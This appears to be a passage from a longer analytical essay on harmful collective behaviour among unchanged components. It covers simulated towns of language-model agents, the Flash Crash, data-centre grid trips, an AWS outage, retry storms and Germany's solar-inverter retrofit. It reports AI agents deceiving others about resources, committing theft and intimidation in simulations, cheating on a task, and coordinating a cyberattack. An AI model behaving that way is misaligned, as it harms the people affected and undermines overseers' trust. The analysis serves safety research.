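The exchange that lasted at least nine days is less alarming than it sounds. A researcher had told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. In doing so, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents. The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, fewer than 7,000 a day. The researchers made three other attempts to start an endless loop. In one, Ash stopped checking its files after about three minutes, and in another, a confused conversation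 ended after six. The third left two background scripts running with no stopping condition. The researchers had designed these tests after an earlier conversation that seemed endless, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, but did not measure how often they do. People initiated most of the agents' actions, often with hostile intent. The researchers also upgraded OpenClaw partway through, so the software around the models changed even though the models did not.

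### Five simulated towns

The company Emergence AI ran a longer and more elaborate experiment, described in *EMERGENCE WORLD*. It set up five simulated towns of ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. The agents had jobs, memories, a town hall where they could vote, and rules against theft, violence and arson. They also had to earn energy to stay alive. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four.

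*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's fuller paper, compares how often each model's agents broke the rules in their own town and in the mixed one. The table combines the two accounts.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Rule-breaking share of actions, own town | Same model in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
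| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | – | – |

(Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent gives 237 violations in the mixed town instead of 352, perhaps because it counts only assault, theft and arson.)

Emergence AI emphasises that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. It concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The two Claude agents in the mixed town broke the rules only 3 times in 8,168 actions, and one of them was responsible for all three. At that rate, ten equally active agents would have broken the rules about 15 times in the all-Claude town, where there were no violations, so the difference may be real. But the pressures of living among violent neighbours could also explain it, without any learning of norms.

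The largest change was in the opposite direction. The three Grok agents in the mixed town broke the rules 10 times in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 times at the rate seen in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them, and that some restraint may also have emerged in the mixed town as a whole, where crime rose quickly and then levelled off. The company's own account contains a simpler explanation for the levelling off, which is that seven of the ten agents had died.

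Agents in the all-Claude town also behaved worse than its crime count suggests. They deceived others about resources in 18 confirmed cases, typically by claiming to have no credits when the records showed that they did. None of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed town came from a Claude agent, but that town had only two Claude agents, so one would expect just three or four deceptions from them at the all-Claude town's rate.

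Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times" but published figures from only one representative run of each. It says the overall pattern was consistent across runs and makes no causal claims about the models. It mostly used the developers' cheaper models. To find out whether an agent's neighbours change its behaviour, an experimenter would need to place the same agent among different neighbours many times. One run of each town isn't enough to separate the neighbours' influence from chance, particularly when early deaths change which agents remain to interact with.

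### Is this adaptation under another name?

Ferrarotti and colleagues describe agents like these as adapting through "in-context learning", and they call *f*ᵢ in their equations a learning function. If they are right, the agents in this section did adapt, so their behaviour is not evidence that collective harm can occur without adaptation.

The definition alone can't settle whether an agent is static, because any learning system can be described as a fixed rule acting on a changing state if we count the weights as part of the state and the training procedure as the rule. The answer depends on what the distinction is for, and it has at least two practical uses. First, it helps us work out how to undo a change. Deleting the text removes a change that exists only in the context, as happened to Ash's suspicion in the new channel, but it does not reverse retraining. Second, it helps us work out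 what an inspection can detect. An inspector can confirm that a model's weights match the ones that passed a test, but that check would not detect that Mira had adopted a new policy.

The objection is largely right, though, for agents that edit their own instructions. An agent that rewrites the instructions it reads at every turn has changed its rule in any ordinary sense, even if its model stays the same. It is more accurate to call this an adaptive agent with a static model.

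The original claim doesn't depend on these cases. The booksellers' multipliers, the four agents sharing a server and the three networks in a ring all follow formulas that experience cannot change, and they still produce runaway prices, growing swings and endless switching. The language-model experiments support a different conclusion, that freezing or certifying a model does not freeze the system it is part of. The objection strengthens that conclusion, because if reading other agents' output counts as learning, a certified model keeps learning after certification.

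Akkil and colleagues argue that safety analysis should cover the whole deployed system, including the agents, their environment and the feedback between them. The naming game supports this better than their own towns, because it has many more runs and shows at which move the preference appears. A buyer can still learn from a certificate for the weights which function they are getting and how it behaved on the contexts the testers tried. But the same certificate would have covered both Doug and Mira when one refused the researcher's request and the other carried it out.

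## Has this happened in deployed systems?

The evidence so far has come from formulas and experiments, in which somebody chose the rules and could check that they stayed fixed. Failures in working systems are harder to interpret because they usually also involve a broken part, a recent update or a careless person. We can sort them by asking whether any component had changed beforehand, whether each component was acting as its makers intended, and what coupled the components.

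### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already lost more than 4% fell by another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The US futures and share regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

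At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second and avoid holding much for long. These traders soon wanted to sell again, and largely sold to one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

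The fund's program counted all of this as volume. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of trading called for selling about 2,430 more, although the traders passing them round had added only 200 to their holdings. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes a loop in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster. Suppose each contract the program sold changed hands *c* times in the following minute. Each sale would then lead to 0.09*c* more sales a minute later. If *c* were above about 11, sales would keep growing, as the booksellers' prices did. If *c* were 5, sales would level off at about 1.8 times the rate that other trading alone would have triggered. The value of *c* that afternoon is unclear.

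By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level. Meanwhile, investors had made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

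In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested whether traders behaved differently on the day of the crash. They used a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each account. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked the 16 busiest of those that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. No new account joined this group on the day of the crash. They then measured, second by second, how the group's holdings moved with prices. While prices were falling, the relationship was statistically about the same as on the three days before. It changed for the slower intermediaries, which they call Market Makers.

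So the fastest programs seem to have traded during the crash as they did on ordinary days. But this is evidence only about their trades, and the code could still have changed. The Market Makers' new pattern could have come from fixed programs meeting unfamiliar prices or from people switching programs off, and we can't determine which from trading records.

Neither group could buy enough to hold the price up, and together they never held more than 6,000 contracts net. According to passages of the official report reprinted by Mother Jones (2010), long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. Most of the remaining 30,000 went to traders who were probably selling the matching shares as they bought the futures. This linked the two markets, and the fall spread from futures to shares.

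People still disagree about the cause. CME Group (2010), the exchange's operator, replied that the fund's order was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. This is a weak defence, because some of that volume came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly. By 2:45 the program had sold 35,000 contracts, nearly six times what both groups of intermediaries were willing to hold. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but a later study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite found that half its orders were market orders, which do. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found no single culprit, since bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and buyers were already scarce. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* complained that five months of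 official work had produced few convincing explanations. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he meant to cancel.

If the prosecutors were right, one participant was far from harmless. But none of these accounts requires a program whose rule changed that afternoon.

### Data centres that left the grid together

The electricity grid provides a clearer case. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, does not give the location in its *Incident Review*, but PJM, the regional grid operator, says it was in the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility.

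After a short circuit, a power line usually switches itself off and then back on, in case the problem has gone, as when a branch touches a wire and then falls away. This line made three attempts from each end, the first two of them simultaneously. The problem had not gone, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby dipped to between 25% and 40% of normal, and the grid's protection correctly cut the line off within 66 milliseconds.

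Data centres ride out such dips on batteries or flywheels, and many also count them. A typical setting switches the data centre to backup power after three dips within one minute, and it stays there until a person reconnects it. This is sensible for the owner, because repeated dips suggest that worse may follow, and losing power to the computers would cost far more than running on backup for a while.

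At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres, and the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the counters.

NERC's timings show that the outcome depended on the match between the two rules. If the second and third attempts from each end had come 45 seconds later, no minute would have contained three dips, and a counter with the typical setting would not have tripped. A counter set to trip after five dips would not have tripped either.

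The lightning device broke, but the line and the counters kept to the same rules and did what their owners intended. The grid's voltage linked them. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by an engineer who designs power systems for data centres, argues that no individual setting was wrong. The industry had copied its designs from site to site, so the sites tripped together. Agents that share a model make correlated choices for much the same reason.

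A test of one data centre alone would have been recorded as a success, because its computers would have kept running and its disconnection would hardly have affected the grid. Even the combined loss did little harm. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators returned the voltage to its normal range by switching off some equipment. NERC was concerned because planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, not a large amount of demand.

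The same area lost about 1,500 MW again in February 2025, and about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand left the grid in the 2026 event after a fault on one line. This raised the voltage, which drove off another 1,099 MW. (The two figures add up to slightly more than PJM's total.) NERC's account of the 2024 event doesn't include this second step, and the data centres had mostly reacted to the same dips. The 2026 event was a cascade as well as a correlated failure, because the second group of data centres reacted to the effects of the first.

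### A hidden defect at Amazon

The equipment in Virginia had many owners, but the cloud outage of October 2025 began among programs that all belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. Thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that the others can carry on if one fails. On the night of 19 October, two of them collided:

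1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
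4. The second Enactor then tidied up by deleting very old plans, including the one now in force.

This left the main address empty and the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

AWS mentions no change to these programs beforehand. Each Enactor followed its code, and the collision required more than one of them. But AWS calls the cause a latent defect, which seems right, because checking the plan's age again at step 3 would have prevented the Enactor from applying the old plan. The case therefore supports the narrow claim that components can do harm together without changing, but it is poor evidence that they can do so without a mistake in the software.

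Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 does not support even the narrow claim. The US trading firm installed new software on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. On that server, the signal meant for the new function activated an obsolete one. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had changed the components just before the failure, so this was an ordinary case of careless deployment.

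### Overload that outlasts its cause

A later stage of the AWS outage is more instructive than the collision that started it, because the failure continued after the original fault was fixed. By 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, engineers had restored DynamoDB's address, but customers still could not start new virtual machines. The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and has to check in with it every few minutes. Many leases had lapsed during the outage, and the program now tried to re-establish them all. There were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished and went back in the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The program made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting its machines at 4:14.

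Later that morning, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic among machines, also became unstable. Their health checks failed on new machines whose network settings had not arrived yet, passed on the next attempt, then failed again. The system kept taking healthy machines out of service and putting them back, and this extra work slowed the checks. The engineers stopped the cycle by turning off the automatic response to failed checks.

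*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named such failures and gave them a shared explanation. A temporary shock overloads a system, and the system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the shock has passed.

The most common of these reactions is the retry. A program that gets no answer sends its request again, which is sensible because messages sometimes get lost. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per step. Its clients send 30 new requests per step and resend any unanswered request every four steps. The table shows the effect of a single burst of extra requests at step 0, using the same numbers and assuming that the server answers everything in order of arrival.

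| Step | Queue after 100 extra requests | Queue after 150 extra requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 145 |
| 3 | 80 | 130 |
| 4 | 75 | 165 |
| 8 | 55 | 250 |
| 12 | 35 | 350 |
| 16 | 15 | 450 |
| 20 | 0 | 635 |

At first both queues shrink by 5 per step, which is the server's spare capacity. An operator who checked the queues at step 3 would think both were recovering. After the smaller burst, the server answers every request before its client would resend it. After the larger one, 40 requests are still waiting at step 4, so their clients send them again. From then on, clients send most requests at least twice. The server receives about 60 requests per step and spends much of its capacity on duplicates of requests it has already answered.

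The clients are still sending only 30 new requests per step, which the server handled easily before the burst. But if they send each request twice, the server can keep up with only about 17 new requests per step. Engineers therefore often have to turn customers away before such a system can recover. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the order in which the server handles requests, and that a server could avoid the failure by answering new requests before retries.

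Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports for this pattern and described 22 cases at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. One case, at IBM, lasted more than three days. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. The sample is limited because companies choose what to publish, and some reports were so vague that Huang and colleagues marked the cases as only plausible.

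About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty update or an unnoticed bug. In many of these cases a component had changed beforehand. But if the overload continues after engineers reverse the update, the same components are facing the same demand as the day before, when everything worked. The system's state is different, for example the length of its queue, and from that state the fixed rules sustain the overload that the update triggered.

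Companies accept this risk partly because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handling 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

Metastable failures can take forms other than overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a private report from a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling, much like the load in the four-agent server example.

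### Are these just bugs?

Computer scientists were discussing such problems well before Bronson and colleagues named this one. In 2006, Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* collected examples of unwanted behaviour that is hard to predict from a system's components. It called for classifying these problems and their causes, and for ways to detect, predict and test for them. Most of the examples came from operating systems and networks, but they also included London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed alarmingly when crowds first walked across it. Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* notes that the examples mostly concern poor performance and unfairness.

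Ethernet capture, one of Mogul's examples, shows how a fair rule can produce an unfair result. Two computers, A and B, share a cable, and each has many messages to send. If both transmit at once, the messages collide, and each computer waits a random number of time slots before trying again. The wait is 0 or 1 slots after a message's first collision, 0 to 3 after the second, and 0 to 7 after the third. The range resets to 0 or 1 for each new message.

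Suppose A gets through first after the initial collision. When the two next collide, A is on a new message and picks 0 or 1, while B is still on its old message and picks from 0 to 3. A has a 5/8 chance of going first and B has a 1/8 chance; otherwise they collide again. If A wins, its chance rises to 13/16 in the next round and B's falls to 1/16. A can keep the cable for a long time, although both computers follow the same rule.

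A class at Brown University discussed Mogul's paper in 2009, and some students thought its examples were simply bad designs. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, argued that ants and drivers act without seeing the whole system, whereas programmers can generally see it. On this view, if a designer fails to predict how a system will behave, the system is just buggy.

This objection is strong for the Enactors, because AWS owned all of them, found the defect and set out to fix it. It is weak for Virginia, where the utility controlled the line's reconnection attempts, the data-centre owners controlled the counters, and apparently nobody had compared the two. For retry storms, its strength varies, because one company may own both the server and its clients, or the server may be a public service whose clients come from strangers.

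Farahbakhsh and colleagues use the word "fault" for a cycle of interactions between components that are each stable in isolation. One could call that a bug in the combined system, but no owner could find it by inspecting only their own part. When the parts have different owners, it may be nobody's job to inspect the combination.

### Where language-model agents fit in

Few similar failures among language-model agents have been publicly documented. There seems to be no published incident in which a deployed group of these agents caused serious harm while every agent was unchanged and doing what its owner wanted. In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated through shared systems while carrying out a cyberattack on another company. This is not a clear example of individually harmless agents causing harm together, because Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, thinks the agents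 were probably already looking for ways to cheat on their task before they began to coordinate.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety. Companies have been running such agents in large numbers for only a short time, and they decide which incidents to publish. The investigators of the Flash Crash could see every E-mini trade by account, and NERC could ask data-centre owners about their settings. Someone investigating an incident between different companies' agents would need to know what model, instructions and surrounding software each agent was using at the time, and what it had read. Without records of these, it would be hard to tell even whether a component had changed.

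Some of the older failures could happen to these agents through the same mechanisms. A language-model agent that resends an unanswered request adds to a retry storm as any other client would. Anthropic's job-queue agents wrote programs that flooded the queue with requests.

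## Why not wait for a failure and then fix it?

Nobody has publicly documented serious harm from deployed language-model agents that were all doing what their owners wanted. The easiest policy might therefore be to wait until such a failure happens, find the cause and fix it. Engineers have made many technologies safer this way, so people who would rather act early have to explain why waiting wouldn't be good enough here.

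### Acting while it is still easy

Much of the case for governing these agents in advance goes back to a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. Once the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge himself advised people to prefer technologies that stay easy to correct, so that early mistakes matter less.

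Anticipatory governance is an attempt to make better use of the early period. The idea took shape in research on nanotechnology, when it was unclear what that field would produce. In *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008), Barben, Fisher and colleagues built it around foresight, engagement and integration. David Guston, one of those colleagues, explains foresight as working through plausible future scenarios, engagement as having members of the public deliberate about them, and integration as bringing social scientists and humanities scholars into the work of scientists and engineers. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston defined anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

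Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, used the same phrase for a reform of government itself. Officials would use long-range foresight in current decisions, coordinate across departments and track results so they could correct course. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers both kinds of work in its 2024 *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*. The framework's five elements are values built into innovation; foresight and technology assessment; engagement with the public and other interested parties; adaptable regulation; and international cooperation. *Steering AI's future*, also from the OECD, applies all five to AI.

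Some of these elements suit the present problem better than others. People at a public meeting would not have discovered that the server with delayed load reports can handle three agents but not four. But they could help decide which failures are worth preventing, a question on which engineers have no special authority.

### The solar panels that would have switched off together

In Germany, people acted on a collective failure before it happened. The European grid runs at 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys writes that rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on Germany's low-voltage networks, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz.

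The rule made sense for those networks, which engineers had designed to deliver power, not to collect it. After a fault, staff must make sure nothing is still feeding a line before they switch it back on. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2014), a paper from the association of European grid operators, explains that the cheapest way to ensure this was to have small generators disconnect at the first sign of an unusual frequency. Local network operators usually set the rules for small generators, while the codes for the main transmission grid generally applied to larger ones. So the people who chose the cut-off were mostly not responsible for keeping the whole grid stable.

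Germany had negligible solar power when the rule came in, but about 31 gigawatts (GW) by the middle of 2012. The European grid could cope with a sudden loss of 3 GW. The German economics ministry (BMWi) says in *Grid-related ancillary services* that about 9 GW of solar capacity would have shut down suddenly at 50.2 Hz in bad conditions, and Döring puts the worst case at about 14 GW. A modest surplus of power would have become a large shortage. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* adds that if all the panels reconnected once the frequency recovered, they could push it back over the limit and shut down again.

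The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during major disturbances in 2003 and 2006. By 2012 there were more solar panels, but their inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output for the grid and control when it disconnects, still followed the same rule. VDE's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release from the German electrical engineers' association, stresses that installers had set the inverters correctly under the rules of the time. DNV points out that nobody could have found the problem by testing a single inverter.

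Grid operators, the solar industry and government bodies began working on a solution in 2010. Safer settings were voluntary for new systems from April 2011 and mandatory from January 2012. In July 2012 the government ordered that most existing systems above 10 kilowatts be refitted. The order appeared in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, as *Verordnung zum Erlass der Systemstabilitätsverordnung und zur Änderung der Anreizregulierungsverordnung* (2012).

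The preferred repair was to make each inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz. Some low-voltage inverters could only switch fully on or off. Technicians set each of these to switch off at one of sixteen frequencies between 50.25 and 51 Hz, with the capacity spread evenly across the sixteen. If all 9 GW had needed this treatment, each step would have removed about 0.56 GW, well below the 3 GW loss that the grid could handle. (Giving agents private random numbers, so that they don't all make the same choice, works for the same reason.) Owners could leave an inverter unchanged if even this repair would have meant replacing it.

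VDE's press release put the cost at €65–175 million for about 315,000 systems, or between €200 and €560 each. The grid operators' page *System Stability Regulation* reports that about 194,000 inverters had their new settings by the end of September 2013, and that by October the operators had reimbursed €6.35 million, half of the cost so far. The full cost to that point was therefore lower than VDE's estimate, at roughly €65 per inverter.

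The work was slower than planned. The last deadline was the end of 2014, which left 29 months for about 400,000 systems by Döring's count, or nearly 14,000 a month. The expected rate in the study behind the programme was 8,500 to 11,000 a month. In August 2014, pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that only about half were done, because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers were involved. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018), a review for the economics ministry, reports that the programme was complete by the end of 2018 and had covered about 500,000 systems.

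### Was it worth the money?

ENTSO-E compared the cost of refitting with the cost of a blackout. At €3.5 million per gigawatt, refitting all 46 GW of unsuitable solar, wind and other small generators in continental Europe would cost €161 million. A blackout that cut off a tenth of a 220 GW demand, at €40 per kilowatt-hour, would cost

22,000,000 kW × €40 = €880 million per hour.

ENTSO-E assumed that one such event would happen every 20 years and that the old equipment would otherwise last another 10 years. The expected loss from a four-hour blackout is then 0.5 × 4 × €880 million = €1.76 billion, about eleven times the cost of refitting.

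This calculation mistakenly treats every event in ENTSO-E's once-in-20-years estimate as a blackout. The estimate is of how often the grid would enter a state where a blackout was a real risk. Refitting would still pay for itself if about one in eleven of these events led to a four-hour blackout. However, the figure of €40 seems to be near the top of the range. At €10, the break-even point would be a little over one in three, which makes the case for refitting much weaker.

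Nobody can say whether the programme prevented a blackout. Döring and colleagues argue that ENTSO-E's worst case overstates the risk because it combines very low demand with strong sunshine, and demand is usually lowest at night. They still simulated that combination, with the unsuitable equipment still in place across Europe. In the simulation, just under 6 GW switched off at 50.2 Hz, which made the frequency fall far enough to disconnect other generators. Twelve seconds after the first disturbance, the frequency was below 49.5 Hz, and only cutting off whole areas could have stopped the decline.

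The German problem was also unusually easy to act on. Engineers knew the exact frequency at which the panels would disconnect. The grid operators had a list of inverter models and the right repair for each. The government could order local network operators to do the work, and Döring notes that owners who refused to cooperate could lose the guaranteed price for their electricity.

A related problem shows what happens when the authority is missing. Many generators across Europe switch off when the frequency falls too low, typically at 49.5 Hz. Germany ordered about 21,000 plants to be refitted for this reason in 2015. But Döring and colleagues found that by 2018 only Germany and Italy had carried out large programmes, while France and Belgium preferred to wait for old inverters to wear out. Their simulation of a full year had 341 hours in which losing one 3 GW power station would have forced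 operators to cut off customers. They concluded that national programmes alone could not remove the danger.

Operators of AI agents are usually in a worse position than the German government was. They rarely know how many agents it would take to make a shared system fail, or which other agents are using it, and no single authority can make all the owners change their settings.

### Four premises and a gap

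The argument for acting early on collective failures among agents has four premises:

1. Such failures can arise without a faulty component.
2. They can develop faster than people can respond.
3. They can cross organisations, so that no owner can see or repair the whole problem.
4. They become costly to prevent once the shared infrastructure is settled.

The first premise has the best support. The German inverters are an example of it, as are the booksellers, the routing ring and the data centres in Virginia. But the premise shows only that inspecting components is not enough. Someone could accept it and still prefer to wait for the first failure and then change how the components interact.

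Some failures happen too fast for people to respond. The simulated European collapse took twelve seconds, and the data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid about as quickly. Chiodo and Müller add that people may fail to see a problem developing, or may adjust to it even while it harms them. Other failures are slower. AWS's engineers had hours to deal with their overload, and the booksellers probably had weeks. Speed also matters less when the damage can be reversed, as much of it was in the Flash Crash.

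Failures in power grids and internet routing can spread across organisations. For AI agents, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed in 2025 that most safety testing took place within individual laboratories. No framework required or even enabled the laboratories to test how their agents would behave together. Some failures stay within one organisation, as when a company's agents overload its own job queue. When a failure does cross organisations, the lack of a common owner makes prevention harder to organise, as well as repair.

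Premise 4 is the weakest. The SIPRI essay says that adding safety measures after wide adoption is often costly and cumbersome, but gives no figures. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues for correcting problems before they become embedded in infrastructure and markets, but presents this as a conceptual claim for others to test. The German programme does provide figures, but they give the premise mixed support. Refitting half a million systems was certainly more expensive than writing a better rule in 2005 would have been, but it was affordable, even though, as FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) explains, technicians had to visit most of the sites.

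Software agents may be even easier to correct. A company that runs ten thousand of them can often change their instructions or limit their requests from one place in an afternoon. Late repair is much harder when many parties have to change together, as with a communication protocol, or when a developer has published a model's weights and cannot recall the copies. So the premise that late repair is hard is plausible for protocols and published models but doubtful for agents that one company controls.

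The argument also has a gap, because all four premises could be true of a failure that does hardly any damage. Nobody seems to have paid $23 million for the book about flies, and the 2024 event in Virginia barely moved the grid's frequency. To justify spending money in advance, the argument needs a further premise that some first failures would be bad enough to be worth preventing. The case for acting early therefore depends heavily on what the agents are connected to, since this premise is easy to defend for electricity but hard to defend for a queue of coding jobs.

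### The case for waiting

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic defence of waiting in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works when people understand a danger and have good reason to expect it. When dangers are unpredictable, he argued, most of the money spent on prevention goes towards dangers that never occur, leaving less to deal with those that do. Strict prevention also stops people from discovering what is safe by trying things out.

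A made-up example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a platform for agents could fail in 20 ways, and exactly one of these failures will occur, costing €100 million. Preventing any one of them costs €4 million, so a budget of €20 million covers five. The same money could instead buy spare capacity, backups and trained staff, which would halve the damage from whichever failure occurs.

If the managers choose five failures at random, they have a one in four chance of preventing the one that would have occurred, and save €25 million on average. The general measures save €50 million, so targeted prevention is better only if the managers' five choices include that failure more than half the time. Wildavsky's position effectively assumes that, with new technologies, their choices usually won't be that accurate.

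The philosopher of technology Alfred Nordmann argues in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that looking too hard for possible futures can make people miss what is in front of them. Fracking was an old idea, but it surprised policymakers because they expected the energy mix to depend on the latest scientific advances. Similarly, regulators who spend their time imagining how societies of AI agents might govern themselves could easily overlook a retry storm.

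Nordmann also thinks it is incoherent to evaluate a transformed future from the present. People who have grown up with a technology will have different values because of it, so judging their world by today's standards is paternalistic. Nordmann considers it hubris to treat Collingridge's dilemma as a problem that experts can solve by intervening at exactly the right moment, because this assumes that somebody can control the course of history.

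Early rules can also do damage. The German cut-off was itself a safety rule, written with local networks in mind when solar power was negligible. It became the hazard when it spread to hundreds of thousands of devices. If each manufacturer had chosen its own setting, the cut-off points might well have varied, and a simultaneous shutdown would have been less likely.

Anyone writing rules for agents today could make the same kind of mistake. A rule that slowed all agents down would help the four that share a server, provided their load reports stayed just as fresh, but could make matters worse if the reports slowed down too. Requiring agents to run on different models would probably reduce collisions over scarce resources, but might cause trouble when agents need to agree. A rule can also block something useful. A cautious regulator might have banned Long and colleagues' supply-chain agents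 because of their occasional bad runs, before anyone found the configuration that cut costs so sharply.

### Preparing for kinds of failure

The usual reply is that people can prepare for a class of failures without predicting any particular one, just as a fire brigade prepares without knowing which house will burn. Nordmann agrees. Firefighters train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant, pilots practise engine failure in a storm, and learner drivers expect a child to follow a ball into the road. Nordmann regards these as preparations for accidents in the world as we know it, because versions of these events have happened before.

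Many collective failures have also happened before in some form. Engineers have seen devices disconnect at a shared threshold, clients flood a server with retries, and programs push prices up by reacting to each other. Preparing for these doesn't require a theory of what society will be like in 2050, so Nordmann's objections hardly apply. Urueña (2022) makes the related point that Nordmann's critique overlooks how varied anticipatory practices are.

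The reply also answers much of Wildavsky's argument, because resilience has to be built before a failure happens. Somebody has to pay in advance for the spare capacity, the backups and a way to stop the agents. In the example above, the €20 million for general measures is therefore as much anticipatory governance as the money for targeted prevention. Even learning from failure takes preparation, because investigators need records that somebody was already keeping.

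Trial and error also works best when small failures come before large ones, but a shared threshold may give no such warning. On a sunny day in 2011, the German panels covered by the rule would have stayed connected at 50.19 Hz, but about 9 GW could have disconnected at 50.2 Hz. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System security with respect to disconnection rules* warned that unsuitable settings can stay hidden until a severe event occurs. In such cases, a long record without accidents is weak evidence of safety, and waiting for the first failure means accepting a large one.

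The reply is less convincing for new failures. In experiments, language-model agents have developed group preferences and sabotaged one another, but nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use or how much harm it would do. Spending heavily to prevent it now would be the kind of bet Wildavsky warned against. It is easier to justify cheap measures, such as keeping records, that also help with other problems.

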